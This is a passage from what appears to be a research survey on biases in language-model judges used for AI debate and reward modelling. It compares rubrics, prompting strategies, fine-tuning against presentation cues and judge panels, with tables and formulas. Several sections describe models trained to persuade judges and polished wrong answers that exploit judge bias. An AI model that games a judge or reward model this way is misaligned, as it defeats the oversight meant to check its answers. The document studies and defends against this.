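A second experiment gives better evidence because the researchers altered the answers directly. They changed the highest-scoring model's answers in one way at a time and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered the model's score by 13%. Making the wording repetitive lowered it by 8%, compressing the answers by 63%, and rewriting them in a sarcastic tone by 96%.

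These changes weren't equally large, since sarcasm affected whole answers and the factual change affected one point in each. GPT-4o mini may also have failed to recognise some of the errors, which Zhou and colleagues would call a judgment error rather than a bias. The judges are also old now. Still, a developer who put "correctness" on the form would probably have expected a false statement to lower the score by more than 13%.

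*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025), a later paper led by Feuer, proposed a way to measure whether judges follow their own marks. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) sets out the calculation for this measure, called schematic adherence. It fits the equation

$$o_i=\beta_0+\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta_j f_{ij}+\varepsilon_i$$

where $o_i$ is the judge's overall verdict on item $i$, $f_{ij}$ is its mark on criterion $j$, the $\beta$ terms are the weights that best reproduce the verdicts, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the marks leave unexplained. A second equation adds squares and products of the marks, in case the judge combines them in a more complicated way. Schematic adherence is the share of the variation in verdicts, $R^2$, that the better of the two equations explains.

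The reported values range from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o mini, so the marks did not explain 90% of the variation in DeepSeek's verdicts or 26% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* treats this unexplained variation as implicit bias, but random inconsistency would also contribute to it.

A high $R^2$ doesn't prove that a judge is fair, because $R^2$ would be 1 if the judge's overall verdict always equalled its mark for style. Developers can prevent hidden weighting by having ordinary software calculate the verdict from the marks with fixed weights. Halo would still affect the marks, though, and the polished argument about the coat could still win by 20 points to 18.

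### A rubric against a bare verdict

Soumik (2026) compared judges with and without a rubric in *Judging the Judges*, a study of nine strategies for reducing bias in five model judges. With the minimal baseline prompt, judges had to give a verdict of A, B or tie, with reasons. With the rubric prompt, they also had to give marks from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. They still wrote the verdict separately, and Soumik recorded that verdict instead of adding up the marks, so the judges could weight the criteria as they liked. A third prompt had no rubric but required judges to analyse the answers step by step before deciding.

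The judges evaluated 400 pairs of chat answers from MT-Bench, labeled with human preferences, and 200 pairs from LLMBar. In each LLMBar pair, one answer is clearly better but the other has superficially attractive features. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human label.

| Judge | MT-Bench, bare verdict | MT-Bench, rubric | MT-Bench, step by step | LLMBar, bare verdict | LLMBar, rubric | LLMBar, step by step |
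|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 83.5% | 84.0% | 83.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 74.0% | 74.0% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 73.4% | 71.9% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 66.5% | 58.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 80.0% | 82.0% | 83.0% |

On MT-Bench, the rubric changed agreement by between −1.0 and +2.2 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The study could reliably detect only changes of about four or five points or more, so it doesn't rule out a small benefit. As in Zhou and colleagues' audit, the human labels may also reflect presentation.

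LLMBar is closer to the problem in debate, since its worse answers are meant to look good. The rubric lowered Llama's score there by 8 points, or 16 of the 200 pairs, and changed the other judges' scores by at most 2 points. Llama's drop was significant on its own, but not after correction for Soumik's 20 comparisons. The rubric's wording may explain why it didn't help. An attractive wrong answer can easily look complete, clear and deeply reasoned, so three of the five criteria could favour it, as they did with the coat.

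### Reasoning first and swapping the order

Step-by-step reasoning worked better than the rubric on LLMBar. It raised Claude's agreement by 13 points and three other judges' agreement by 3 or 4 points, but only Claude's gain was statistically significant.

Some of Claude's gain may have come from calling fewer ties. On MT-Bench, it called 98 of the 400 pairs a tie under the bare prompt and only 14 when it reasoned first. A tie is always wrong on LLMBar, so if Claude also gave up most of its ties there, its agreement would have risen even if it got no better at telling which answer was better. A debate judge has to pick a side, so it would get this part of the gain without reasoning step by step. Kenton and colleagues, whose judges did have to choose, found that this kind of reasoning made no difference or did harm.

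Ties also explain the uneven results of swapping the order of the answers. The judge sees each pair twice, with the answers in opposite positions, and the verdict becomes a tie unless the judge picks the same answer both times. Swapping raised agreement on MT-Bench for all five judges, by 0.7 to 4.7 points, and lowered it on LLMBar for all five, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. People had called 97 of the MT-Bench pairs ties, many more than most of the judges did under the bare prompt, so extra ties had a fair chance of being right. On LLMBar, every extra tie was a mistake. Judging debates this way would require another rule for when the two verdicts differ, such as averaging the judge's probabilities over the two orders.

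One strategy combined swapping with a single prompt that asked for the rubric and step-by-step reasoning. It produced the best results on MT-Bench, including 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 69.5% for Claude. The difference between those two is only six pairs out of 400, though Soumik presents it as a cheap model outperforming an expensive one. On LLMBar, the same strategy reduced Llama's agreement from 66.5% to 53.5% and GPT-4o's from 73.4% to 65.3%.

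The study needs careful reading because it has one author and contradicts itself in places. According to one passage, all five judges preferred shorter answers, but the results show that three preferred longer ones. The number of MT-Bench improvements that survive correction for multiple comparisons is also inconsistent, with three in the abstract and two in the discussion.

Whether Claude's disputed gain from step-by-step reasoning is significant depends on which of the paper's two statistical tests one uses. The correction method sorts the 20 p-values and requires the third smallest to be below 0.05/18, or about 0.0028. Claude's gain meets that threshold in a regression that covers all the strategies (p = 0.0009) but not in a simpler paired test (p = 0.004). None of the rubric's gains was significant by either test, so the choice of test doesn't affect the conclusion about rubrics. Soumik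 ran the experiments between April and June 2025, and newer models have since replaced all five judges.

### Markdown and padding

Soumik also tested how judges respond to markdown, the code that produces headings, bullet points and bold text. The judges compared 50 pairs of answers, seeing each pair in both orders. The two answers in a pair had the same content, but one was in markdown and the other in plain prose. Each judge's score is the share of its verdicts for the markdown answer minus the share for the plain one. A judge that called every pair a tie would score 0, and one that always chose markdown would score 1.

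With the bare prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude 0.68, Llama 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10. The preference for markdown was strongest on technical and factual questions, reaching 1.00 for both Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro in mathematics, and weakest in creative writing. Soumik acknowledges that headings and lists may make technical answers easier to read, but Soumik and a second human annotator chose markdown only 57% of the time on 30 of the pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time.

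Step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference without removing it, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the combined strategy, where the judges also filled in the rubric, the scores were 0.73 and 0.74, close to where they started. Swapping the order alone changed the preference by no more than 0.06, so the rubric probably cancelled most of the benefit of reasoning. A rubric line for clarity may encourage judges to give credit for headings and bullet points, or filling in the rubric may replace more careful analysis. With only 50 questions, some of the difference could also be due to chance.

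The same prompts made several judges more favourable to padding. In another 50 pairs, one answer was on average 2.8 times as long as the other but was written to add no new facts. The scores below work the same way, and a positive number means the judge preferred the longer answer.

| Judge | Bare verdict | Step by step | Combined strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
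| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |

A developer who had checked only for markdown would have missed this side effect of step-by-step reasoning.

The answers in each pair were meant to have equally good content, so the scores measure which way a cue pushes a close decision, but not how often a well-formatted wrong answer would beat a plain right one.

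### Consistent marks and fair marks

The best-supported argument for rubrics is that they improve reliability, meaning that different raters, or the same rater on different days, give similar marks. In 2007, Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies of rubrics in education. They concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially when they are analytic and come with examples or training, but that rubrics alone don't ensure validity, which is whether a mark measures the quality it is supposed to measure.

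Greater reliability can even strengthen the effect of a presentation cue. Suppose that the right argument deserves 0.3 points more than the wrong one on a five-point scale, that polish adds 0.5 points to whichever side uses it, and that every mark contains random error with a standard deviation of 1. A holistic judge gives each argument one mark. A rubric judge averages five marks, each with its own random error, but halo adds the same 0.5 points to all five. If $n$ is the number of marks, the chance that the right argument wins is

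$$P(\text{right})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.3\pm0.5}{\sqrt{2/n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal-curve share, as before, and the sign is plus when the right side has the polish and minus when the wrong side has it.

| Judge | Polish on the wrong side | Polish on the right side | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic (one mark) | 44% | 71% | 58% | 27 points |
| Rubric (average of five marks) | 38% | 90% | 64% | 52 points |

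The rubric judge is more accurate on average than the holistic judge, because averaging its five marks removes some of the random error. It is also almost twice as sensitive to polish, because averaging doesn't reduce an error that all five marks share. In training, debaters who learned to polish wrong answers would win more often under the rubric judge.

Model judges' scores also depend on how the rubric orders and labels its scores. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025), five models scored single answers from 1 to 5, using a description of each score. On a set of 2,780 answers, listing the descriptions from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5 changed 24% of GPT-4o's scores and 46% of those from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. Replacing the numbers with letter grades changed 18% of GPT-4o's scores and 31% of Qwen3-8B's. Some of these changes may be ordinary random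 variation, which the researchers didn't subtract.

Although the scores were unstable, they agreed with human scores about as well after the order was reversed. GPT-4o's correlation with human scores went from 0.57 to 0.58, and Qwen3-8B's went from 0.51 to 0.52. Nearly half of a judge's marks could therefore change without making it noticeably better or worse at ranking answers.

Giving the judge a model answer worth full marks had a larger effect, changing 46% of GPT-4o's scores on the same set. Li and colleagues found that it produced some of the closest agreement with human scores. Model answers worth only 1 to 4 points tended to pull several judges' marks towards the same score. Debate judges wouldn't usually have a full-mark answer for comparison.

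Detailed instructions can also make a judge stricter without making it better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten reasoning models, partly on 600 question-and-answer pairs that the judges had to mark as accurate or inaccurate. More detailed prompts reduced the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, but the choice of prompt rarely affected their accuracy. The judges accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected more right ones. A rubric with a long list of requirements could have the same effect by giving the judge more grounds for rejecting an answer, though a detailed prompt isn't necessarily a rubric.

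## Fine-tuning language-model judges against presentation cues

Fine-tuning changes the judge itself, whereas instructions and rubrics work only while they are in the prompt. Fine-tuning is also one of the few remedies that work on reward models.

In most methods, the developer takes a question with a better and a worse answer, adds an attractive cue to the worse one, and trains the judge to prefer the better one. The two arguments about the coat would make a typical training pair, with the plain argument labeled as better. After thousands of such pairs, the judge should stop favoring answers for having headings and references, though it may start marking answers down for them.

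### Attractive wrong answers

*OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) used an early version of the recipe. The researchers first asked GPT-4 to write wrong answers that exploited a particular bias, but it struggled to make them difficult enough. Asking for particular kinds of error worked better. In one method, GPT-4 slightly altered the user's request and answered the altered version. The researchers paired this detailed answer to the wrong question with a weaker model's answer to the original request. In the other method, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote an answer with a deliberate flaw, such as describing the kookaburra as native to Korea. The researchers then discarded every pair that two existing judges both got right, and kept 8,504.

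Park and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on 268,000 human preference examples, once with the new pairs and once without. They tested both versions on 80 hand-made cases, showing each case in both orders. The new pairs raised accuracy from 66% to 85%, or from 106 to 136 correct verdicts out of 160.

Most of this gain had little to do with presentation. Half of the 30 extra correct verdicts came from cases where the user left out something the request needed, such as the text to be summarized, and the wrong answer invented it. Only five came from the cases about length and concrete-looking detail, where the judge had already been right 52 times out of 62. A reward model improved much more on length, from 14 to 28 correct verdicts out of 34, but it fell from 22 to 14 out of 24 on cases where the wrong answer repeated familiar knowledge instead of following the request.

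Park and colleagues suggest that the pairs helped because they reversed a pattern in existing datasets. GPT-4 had written most of the preferred answers in those datasets, so judges learned to favor its style, but it had written most of the rejected answers in the new pairs. A judge trained on the new pairs could learn to penalize that style instead of ignoring it. The researchers acknowledge that a set of counterexamples "naturally introduces a bias in the opposite direction", and they recommend using theirs only alongside other data. They couldn't have detected such a bias with their one-sided test cases.

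### Reinforcement learning for generative judges

Zhou and colleagues targeted the same twelve cues as in their audit. They started from a large set of human preferences and kept each preferred answer unchanged. For cues of wording, layout and identity, they had GPT-4o write extra wrong answers, each with a subtle error and one heavily emphasised cue. For the other cues, such as the order of the answers, they changed the prompt.

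GPT-4o then checked that the preferred answer was still the better one, which removed 11.9% of the examples. Because a model may judge its own output too leniently, the researchers repeated the check with a model from another family, and the two models agreed on 83.7% of the examples. Two doctoral students examined 100 of the examples that had passed and found the intended cue in 87 and the intended order of quality in 96.

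To train a generative judge, Zhou and colleagues first had it imitate GPT-4o's written reasoning on 100 examples of each bias. They then used a form of reinforcement learning called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The judge writes four judgments of the same pair, and each one earns a reward:

$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the verdict is correct}\\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}\;-\;\begin{cases}0.5 & \text{if the format is wrong}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

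GRPO compares each reward with the average for the group. If three of the four judgments are correct and all are in the right format, the average is 0.75, so the correct judgments are 0.25 above it and the wrong one is 0.75 below. Training then makes the reasoning in the correct judgments more likely and the reasoning in the wrong one less likely. If all four earn the same reward, the judge learns nothing from the pair, so it learns most from pairs it sometimes gets wrong. Another term in the formula limits how much training changes the judge.

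The reward depends on the verdict and the format, but not on the judge's reasons. A judge gets a reward of 1 for rejecting the polished argument about the coat, whether it found the arithmetic mistake or has learned to reject anything with a reference to a book.

### A contrastive loss for reward models

A reward model writes no reasoning, so Zhou and colleagues trained its scores directly. Their baseline was a hinge loss, which compares one preferred answer with one rejected answer and stops pushing the scores apart once the gap reaches a set margin. Their own method compares the preferred answer with several rejected ones at once, using a loss called InfoNCE:

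$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{s(q,r^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,r^+)/\tau}+e^{s(q,r^-)/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{s(q,\tilde r_i^-)/\tau}}$$

Here $s(q,r)$ is the model's score for answer $r$ to question $q$. The numerator contains the score of the preferred answer, $r^+$. The denominator contains the same term, plus one for the original rejected answer, $r^-$, and one for each of the $n$ rejected answers with an added cue, $\tilde r_i^-$. The fraction is the preferred answer's share of the total, and the loss shrinks as that share grows. The temperature $\tau$, which Zhou and colleagues set to 0.5, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate.

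Suppose a reward model gives the plain, correct argument about the coat a score of 1, an ordinary wrong argument 0.5 and the polished wrong argument 1.5. With $\tau$ at 0.5, the correct argument's share is

$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{1}+e^{3}}=\frac{7.4}{30.2}\approx 24\%$$

and the loss is 1.41. The polished argument has 67% of the total and the ordinary wrong one has 9%, so training pushes the polished argument's score down much harder. If its score falls to 0.5, the correct argument's share rises to 58% and the loss falls to 0.55.

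A model can lower this score by noticing the mistake or by penalizing polish. The added examples contain no polished correct answers to discourage it from penalizing polish, though the ordinary preference data may contain some.

### Less sensitivity, at a small cost elsewhere

Zhou and colleagues trained one generative judge and two reward models, all based on small open models from 2024. The table gives their accuracy on the original pairs and on the altered pairs, where most of the cues favour the worse answer. BSR (bias sensitivity rate) is the share of correct verdicts that became wrong after the change. JudgeBench is a separate set of difficult pairs in which one answer is objectively correct.

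| Judge | Training | Original pairs | Altered pairs | BSR | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (generative) | None | 71.8% | 61.4% | 26.9% | 37.1% |
| | Same method, no cue examples | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% | 53.4% |
| | OffsetBias data | 74.8% | 66.9% | 20.5% | 51.4% |
| | With cue examples | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (reward model) | Hinge loss, no cue examples | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% | 60.9% |
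| | OffsetBias data | 77.4% | 60.9% | 29.6% | 61.4% |
| | InfoNCE with cue examples | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% | 58.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | Hinge loss, no cue examples | 79.8% | 60.0% | 31.2% | 60.6% |
| | OffsetBias data | 78.4% | 63.5% | 27.7% | 60.0% |
| | InfoNCE with cue examples | 77.2% | 83.7% | 9.3% | 56.6% |

The cue examples roughly halved the generative judge's BSR compared with the same training without them, and cut the reward models' BSR by about two thirds. The general OffsetBias pairs had much less effect. This suggests that a judge needs examples of the particular cues. However, the comparison for the generative judge is not quite fair, because its OffsetBias version was trained without reinforcement learning.

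The cue examples lowered the Qwen reward model's BSR more than the new loss, InfoNCE, did. Training on the cue examples with the ordinary hinge loss cut the BSR from 33.3% to 14.4%, while InfoNCE without those examples only cut it to 30.4%. For the generative judge, imitating GPT-4o's reasoning barely changed the BSR, and reinforcement learning accounted for most of the improvement.

Agreement on JudgeBench fell by 3.7 points for the generative judge and by 2.6 and 4.0 points for the reward models. This matters for debate because a debate judge also has to pick the correct answer. The drop may be avoidable, since agreement rose from 60.9% to 63.1% for the Qwen reward model trained on cue examples with the hinge loss. But Zhou and colleagues report only one figure for each setting, and differences this small could come from chance variation between training runs.

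Another of their general benchmarks, RM-Bench, is closer to a crossed test because both its correct and its subtly wrong answers appear in plainer and more elaborate styles. On RM-Bench, the two reward models gained 1.5 and 2.8 points over their hinge-loss versions, while the generative judge lost 2.5 points. The reward models may therefore have become slightly better at choosing correct answers when length and formatting vary. The published averages don't show whether any of the judges had started to penalise the elaborate styles.

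All twelve cues in the test also appeared in the training data, so the improvement may not extend to other cues. The small critic RBD-8B, for example, gave poor advice about unfamiliar cues.

### A possible sign of overcorrection

All three judges trained on cue examples scored higher on the altered pairs, where the worse answer had the cues, than on the originals. The generative judge scored 77.4% on the altered pairs against 72.1% on the originals, and the two reward models scored 80.5% against 75.5% and 83.7% against 77.2%. A judge that ignored the cues should score about the same on both. The higher scores on the altered pairs would be expected if the judges had learned to penalize answers with the cues.

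The number of corrected mistakes also suggests that adding a cue to the wrong answer now helped the judges. The generative judge was wrong on 27.9% of the original pairs, and its published accuracy and BSR imply that it got nearly half of those right once the cue was added. The two reward models corrected about 60% of their original mistakes. When trained without the cue examples, each of the three judges corrected about a quarter.

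Zhou and colleagues don't discuss overcorrection. Another possible explanation for their figures is that the rewriting made the wrong answers' errors easier to see. Added detail gives an answer more places to go wrong, and padding can make a weak answer worse. For most cues, the Gemini 2.5 Pro filter also tended to keep altered pairs with a clear winner. The researchers didn't apply it to the original versions, so some of those may have had less clear winners.

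The eighteen judges in the audit provide a partial check, since they saw the same altered pairs. None did better on these than on the originals, and even the least sensitive lost about two points. If rewriting had made the pairs much easier, one might expect at least one of the steadier judges to gain. But a judge that still slightly favoured the cues could lose as much from that bias as it gained from the easier pairs. The evidence leans towards overcorrection but does not establish it, and a crossed test would settle the question.

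The order of the answers may also contribute to the generative judge's results. In the position test, the better answer came first in the original version and second in the altered one. If the training examples followed the same pattern, the judge could have learned to favour the second answer. Answer order can't explain the reward models' results, because they score each answer separately and weren't evaluated on that test.

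### How many counterexamples?

Overcorrection depends partly on how common the counterexamples are. Suppose the ordinary training data contain 100 pairs in which only one answer cites a source, and the citing answer is better in 60 of them. A judge will learn to give some weight to citations. If the developer adds 20 pairs in which only the worse answer has a citation, the citing answer is better in 60 of 120, and citations no longer predict which answer is better. If the developer adds 100, the citing answer is better in 60 of 200, and the judge can gain accuracy by penalizing citations.

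Zhou and colleagues varied this proportion for their generative judge. In the table, the gap is accuracy on the altered pairs minus accuracy on the originals. RMB is a general benchmark for judges.

| Cue examples per four ordinary ones | Original pairs | Altered pairs | Gap | BSR | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 64.9% | −8.2 points | 20.7% | 61.6% |
| 1 | 72.1% | 77.4% | +5.3 points | 10.8% | 60.7% |
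| 2 | 76.0% | 76.2% | +0.2 points | 15.1% | 59.7% |
| 3 | 70.0% | 78.9% | +8.9 points | 11.1% | 57.3% |
| 4 | 71.3% | 78.2% | +6.9 points | 11.9% | 53.2% |

The researchers chose one cue example for every four ordinary ones, which gave the lowest BSR. The judge trained with two cue examples for every four was the most accurate on the original pairs, and its accuracy was almost the same on the altered ones. If the altered pairs were no easier, this judge discounted the cues best of the five, yet it had the highest BSR of the four trained on cue examples. In a one-sided test like this, overcorrecting can lower a judge's BSR.

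The choice isn't clear-cut, since the judge trained with two did slightly worse on three of the four general benchmarks. The gaps also rise and fall without a pattern as the proportion increases, which suggests another training run might rank the judges differently. The decline on RMB is steadier. Zhou and colleagues think too many cue examples dilute what the judge learns about quality.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used human preferences to decide how far such training should go. For each of five cues (length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness), they made 100 pairs of answers that differed mainly in that cue, and three people chose between the answers in each pair. By this standard, a judge overvalues jargon if it prefers the jargon-heavy answer more often than people do, and undervalues it if it prefers that answer less often.

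Their training method, counterfactual data augmentation, is another version of the one-sided recipe. Where neither answer in an existing training pair showed a cue, GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer to include it. The researchers then fine-tuned existing reward models on a mix of these pairs and ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI answers. On average, the models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of pairs after fine-tuning, down from 39.4%, and their overall scores on the general benchmark RewardBench hardly changed.

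Fine-tuning reduced disagreement on the cues that the models had overvalued, by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, which Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute to overcorrection. Before training, the models had preferred lists about as often as people did and flattery less often, so there was no excess preference to remove. Developers who train against a cue without first measuring how the judge responds to it can create a bias that wasn't there.

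People may give lists too much credit, so a judge that values lists less than they do could be closer to the truth. A debate experiment with known answers could compare the judge's verdicts with the correct ones instead of with the human majority's.

### Pairs in which the cue should make no difference

One-sided pairs show a judge which answer should win, but not that it should ignore a cue. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that adds examples to teach this more directly. Crome uses two kinds of training pair.

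A causal pair consists of an answer and a language model's rewrite of it, which improves or damages one real quality, such as factual accuracy, and changes as little else as possible. In the coat example, the model could change "A fifth of 120 is 24" to "A fifth of 120 is 20", which brings the price back to 100. Both versions are equally plain, so the judge has to check the arithmetic to tell which is better.

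A neutral pair is labeled a tie because neither answer should win. The main version of Crome makes these pairs by attaching two answers to an unrelated question. For example, if the question is when swallows migrate, both arguments about the coat are useless, so the polished one should score no higher than the plain one. The developer doesn't need to list presentation cues, because the answers already differ in the ways answers usually do.

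The loss treats the two kinds of pair differently. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores and $\sigma$ is a function that converts it into a probability between 0 and 1, then

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{\text{preferences}}\log\sigma(\Delta)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{\text{ties}}\tfrac12\left[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

(The published formula has an extra minus sign in the second part, which would reward large differences between tied answers. The version here follows the researchers' description.)

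The first part covers the ordinary and causal pairs, and it shrinks as the better answer's lead grows. The second part covers the neutral pairs and is smallest when the two scores are equal. A neutral pair contributes 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2 in either direction, so a judge that gives polish two extra points receives the same penalty as one that takes two points away. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much the neutral pairs count, and Srivastava and colleagues gave them the same weight as the others.

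Crome raised the accuracy of a small model, Gemma 2 9B, on RewardBench from 81.2% with ordinary training to 87.8%, while an earlier augmentation method, RRM, reached 82.5%. Srivastava and colleagues also tested both methods on reWordBench, which applies 23 changes that should not affect the verdict, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. Crome was more accurate than RRM on 21 of them. But its accuracy was still 19.8% lower on reWordBench than on RewardBench, compared with 21.5% lower for RRM.

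The neutral pairs contributed to these gains, since every version of Crome that used them beat the version trained on causal pairs alone. But a judge trained on the pairs with unrelated questions could learn to score irrelevant answers equally and still favour polish when both answers address the question.

Srivastava and colleagues also tried a more direct kind of neutral pair, in which a model rewrote the worse answer to match the better one's content but kept the original style. For the coat, the polished argument would keep its heading and its reference to Hartwell but give the correct sum, and the judge would have to call it a tie with the plain argument. Training with these rewrites did best on reWordBench, while training with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. They preferred unrelated questions because a rewrite rarely matches the content exactly, and labeling unequal answers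 a tie trains the judge to ignore a real difference.

Both kinds of pair discourage a general penalty for presentation, but neither experiment tested separate cues in a crossed design. So it isn't known how Crome would compare with Zhou and colleagues' training if the cue were on the correct side. Crome also relies on another model to identify which qualities matter and change them. That model can easily insert an error into an argument about percentages, but may be unable to improve an argument on a question that nobody can answer yet.

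### Judges trained on debates

The judges described so far learned from separate answers to users' requests. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) instead trained a judge on debates and consultancies. They fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo on the verdicts that Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues had collected from human judges who had not read the stories under discussion.

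Fine-tuning GPT-4 Turbo as a judge was meant to correct two faults that had little to do with polished presentation. The model stated probabilities that were too extreme, and it agreed with a consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant argued for the right answer only half the time. After fine-tuning, it was more accurate and better calibrated on both debates and consultancies not seen in training.

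The correction for agreeableness didn't transfer well to a new consultant. Arnesen and colleagues used a much smaller model, Llama 3 8B, as their consultant, and the fine-tuned judge at first accepted its answer only 36% of the time. They suspect that this consultant was less skilled than the humans and GPT-4 models in the judge's training data, or just different from them. After they trained the consultant to persuade the judge, the acceptance rate rose to about half, but the judge became no more accurate.

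Debate training worked better, with the judge's accuracy rising by 4 percentage points as the debaters learned to win. The debaters came to quote almost twice as many words from the story, while the consultant's quotations became fewer and more repetitive. The debaters' success also carried over to GPT-4o, which had not been trained as a judge. Across different versions of the debater, win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultant. The debaters had probably found arguments that work on judges in general, while the consultant had found some that worked mainly on the trained judge. According to Arnesen and colleagues, an earlier attempt to train debaters, described in Ansh Radhakrishnan's 2023 debate update from Anthropic, had not significantly improved the judge's accuracy.

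Part of debate's advantage came from having a case for each side. The judge was right 68% of the time after a single consultancy. When the researchers ran separate consultancies for both answers and averaged the results, accuracy rose to 72%, as one would expect if some of the judge's errors came from a general readiness to believe or doubt. Showing the judge both consultants' speeches together raised accuracy to 75%, and debate reached 77%. One-round debates, in which neither side could reply to the other, helped the judge about as much as two-round debates, so rebuttals seem to have made little difference.

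Arnesen and colleagues didn't vary presentation, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning made the judge less sensitive to it. Training on human verdicts could preserve that sensitivity. If a confident tone led some human judges to choose a wrong answer, a model trained to predict their verdicts will learn to make the same mistake. Training on the correct answers, which both sets of debates include, would avoid this.

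Training a judge on correct verdicts isn't enough to keep it from overcorrecting against confidence if confident debaters are wrong more often in the training set. A developer could write two versions of each debate, one with the confident tone on the correct side and one with it on the incorrect side, and give both the same correct verdict. A judge that either favoured or punished confidence would then lose reward on one of the two versions. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Zhou and colleagues describe using reinforcement learning for a similar purpose, to stop a cue from predicting the verdict.

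## Panels of judges

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges into one without changing the judges themselves. It can outvote a mistake that only one member makes, so it works best when members make mistakes on different debates. Errors caused by presentation are harder to outvote because every member reads the same confident sentences and references, and so may make the same mistake.

### When a majority vote helps

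Suppose three judges each pick the right side 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three judges are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3+3\times0.7^2\times0.3=0.343+0.441\approx 78\%$$

Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result, generalises this calculation. Adding independent voters makes the majority more reliable if each voter is right more than half of the time, and less reliable if each is right less than half of the time. If polish on the wrong side of a debate lowers each judge's accuracy to 40%, the majority of three independent judges is right only 35% of the time.

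In the table, the same polish raises each judge to 90% when it is on the right side.

| Panel | Polish on the wrong side | Polish on the right side | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 40% | 90% | 65% | 50 points |
| Three judges | 35% | 97% | 66% | 62 points |
| Nine judges | 27% | 99.9% | 63% | 73 points |

The panel of nine is slightly less accurate on average than a single judge and much more sensitive to polish. A panel can still help when a shared cue is too weak to mislead most of its members. If polish on the wrong side lowered each judge's accuracy only to 60%, for example, a majority of three judges would be right 65% of the time.

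### How many judges a panel is worth

In this example, the judges' mistakes are independent once we know which side has the polish. Across all the debates, however, their mistakes are correlated, because polish on the wrong side makes every judge more likely to fail at the same time. The correlation between two judges' errors is about 0.27. For $n$ judges whose errors each have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average pairwise correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

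$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right]$$

and the panel is worth the following number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If $\rho$ is 0, the variance shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. Otherwise it never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$, and no panel is worth more than $1/\rho$ independent judges. With a correlation of 0.27, three judges are worth 1.9 independent ones, and even a panel of a thousand is worth fewer than four.

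Recent studies of language models found similar figures. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.39, which made nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. About half of the errors on those items were false findings of contradiction. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, so even a unanimous verdict carried only as much evidence as one from 3.5 independent judges. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

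*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses a related formula to predict how accurate such a panel will be. The formula lets a judge's chance of being right vary from item to item, since some items mislead almost everyone. It predicts that three judges who are each right 70% of the time, and whose errors have a correlation of 0.39, will reach 72% accuracy by majority vote, compared with 78% if their errors were independent. For panels made up of one model, predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 8 to 9 percentage points.

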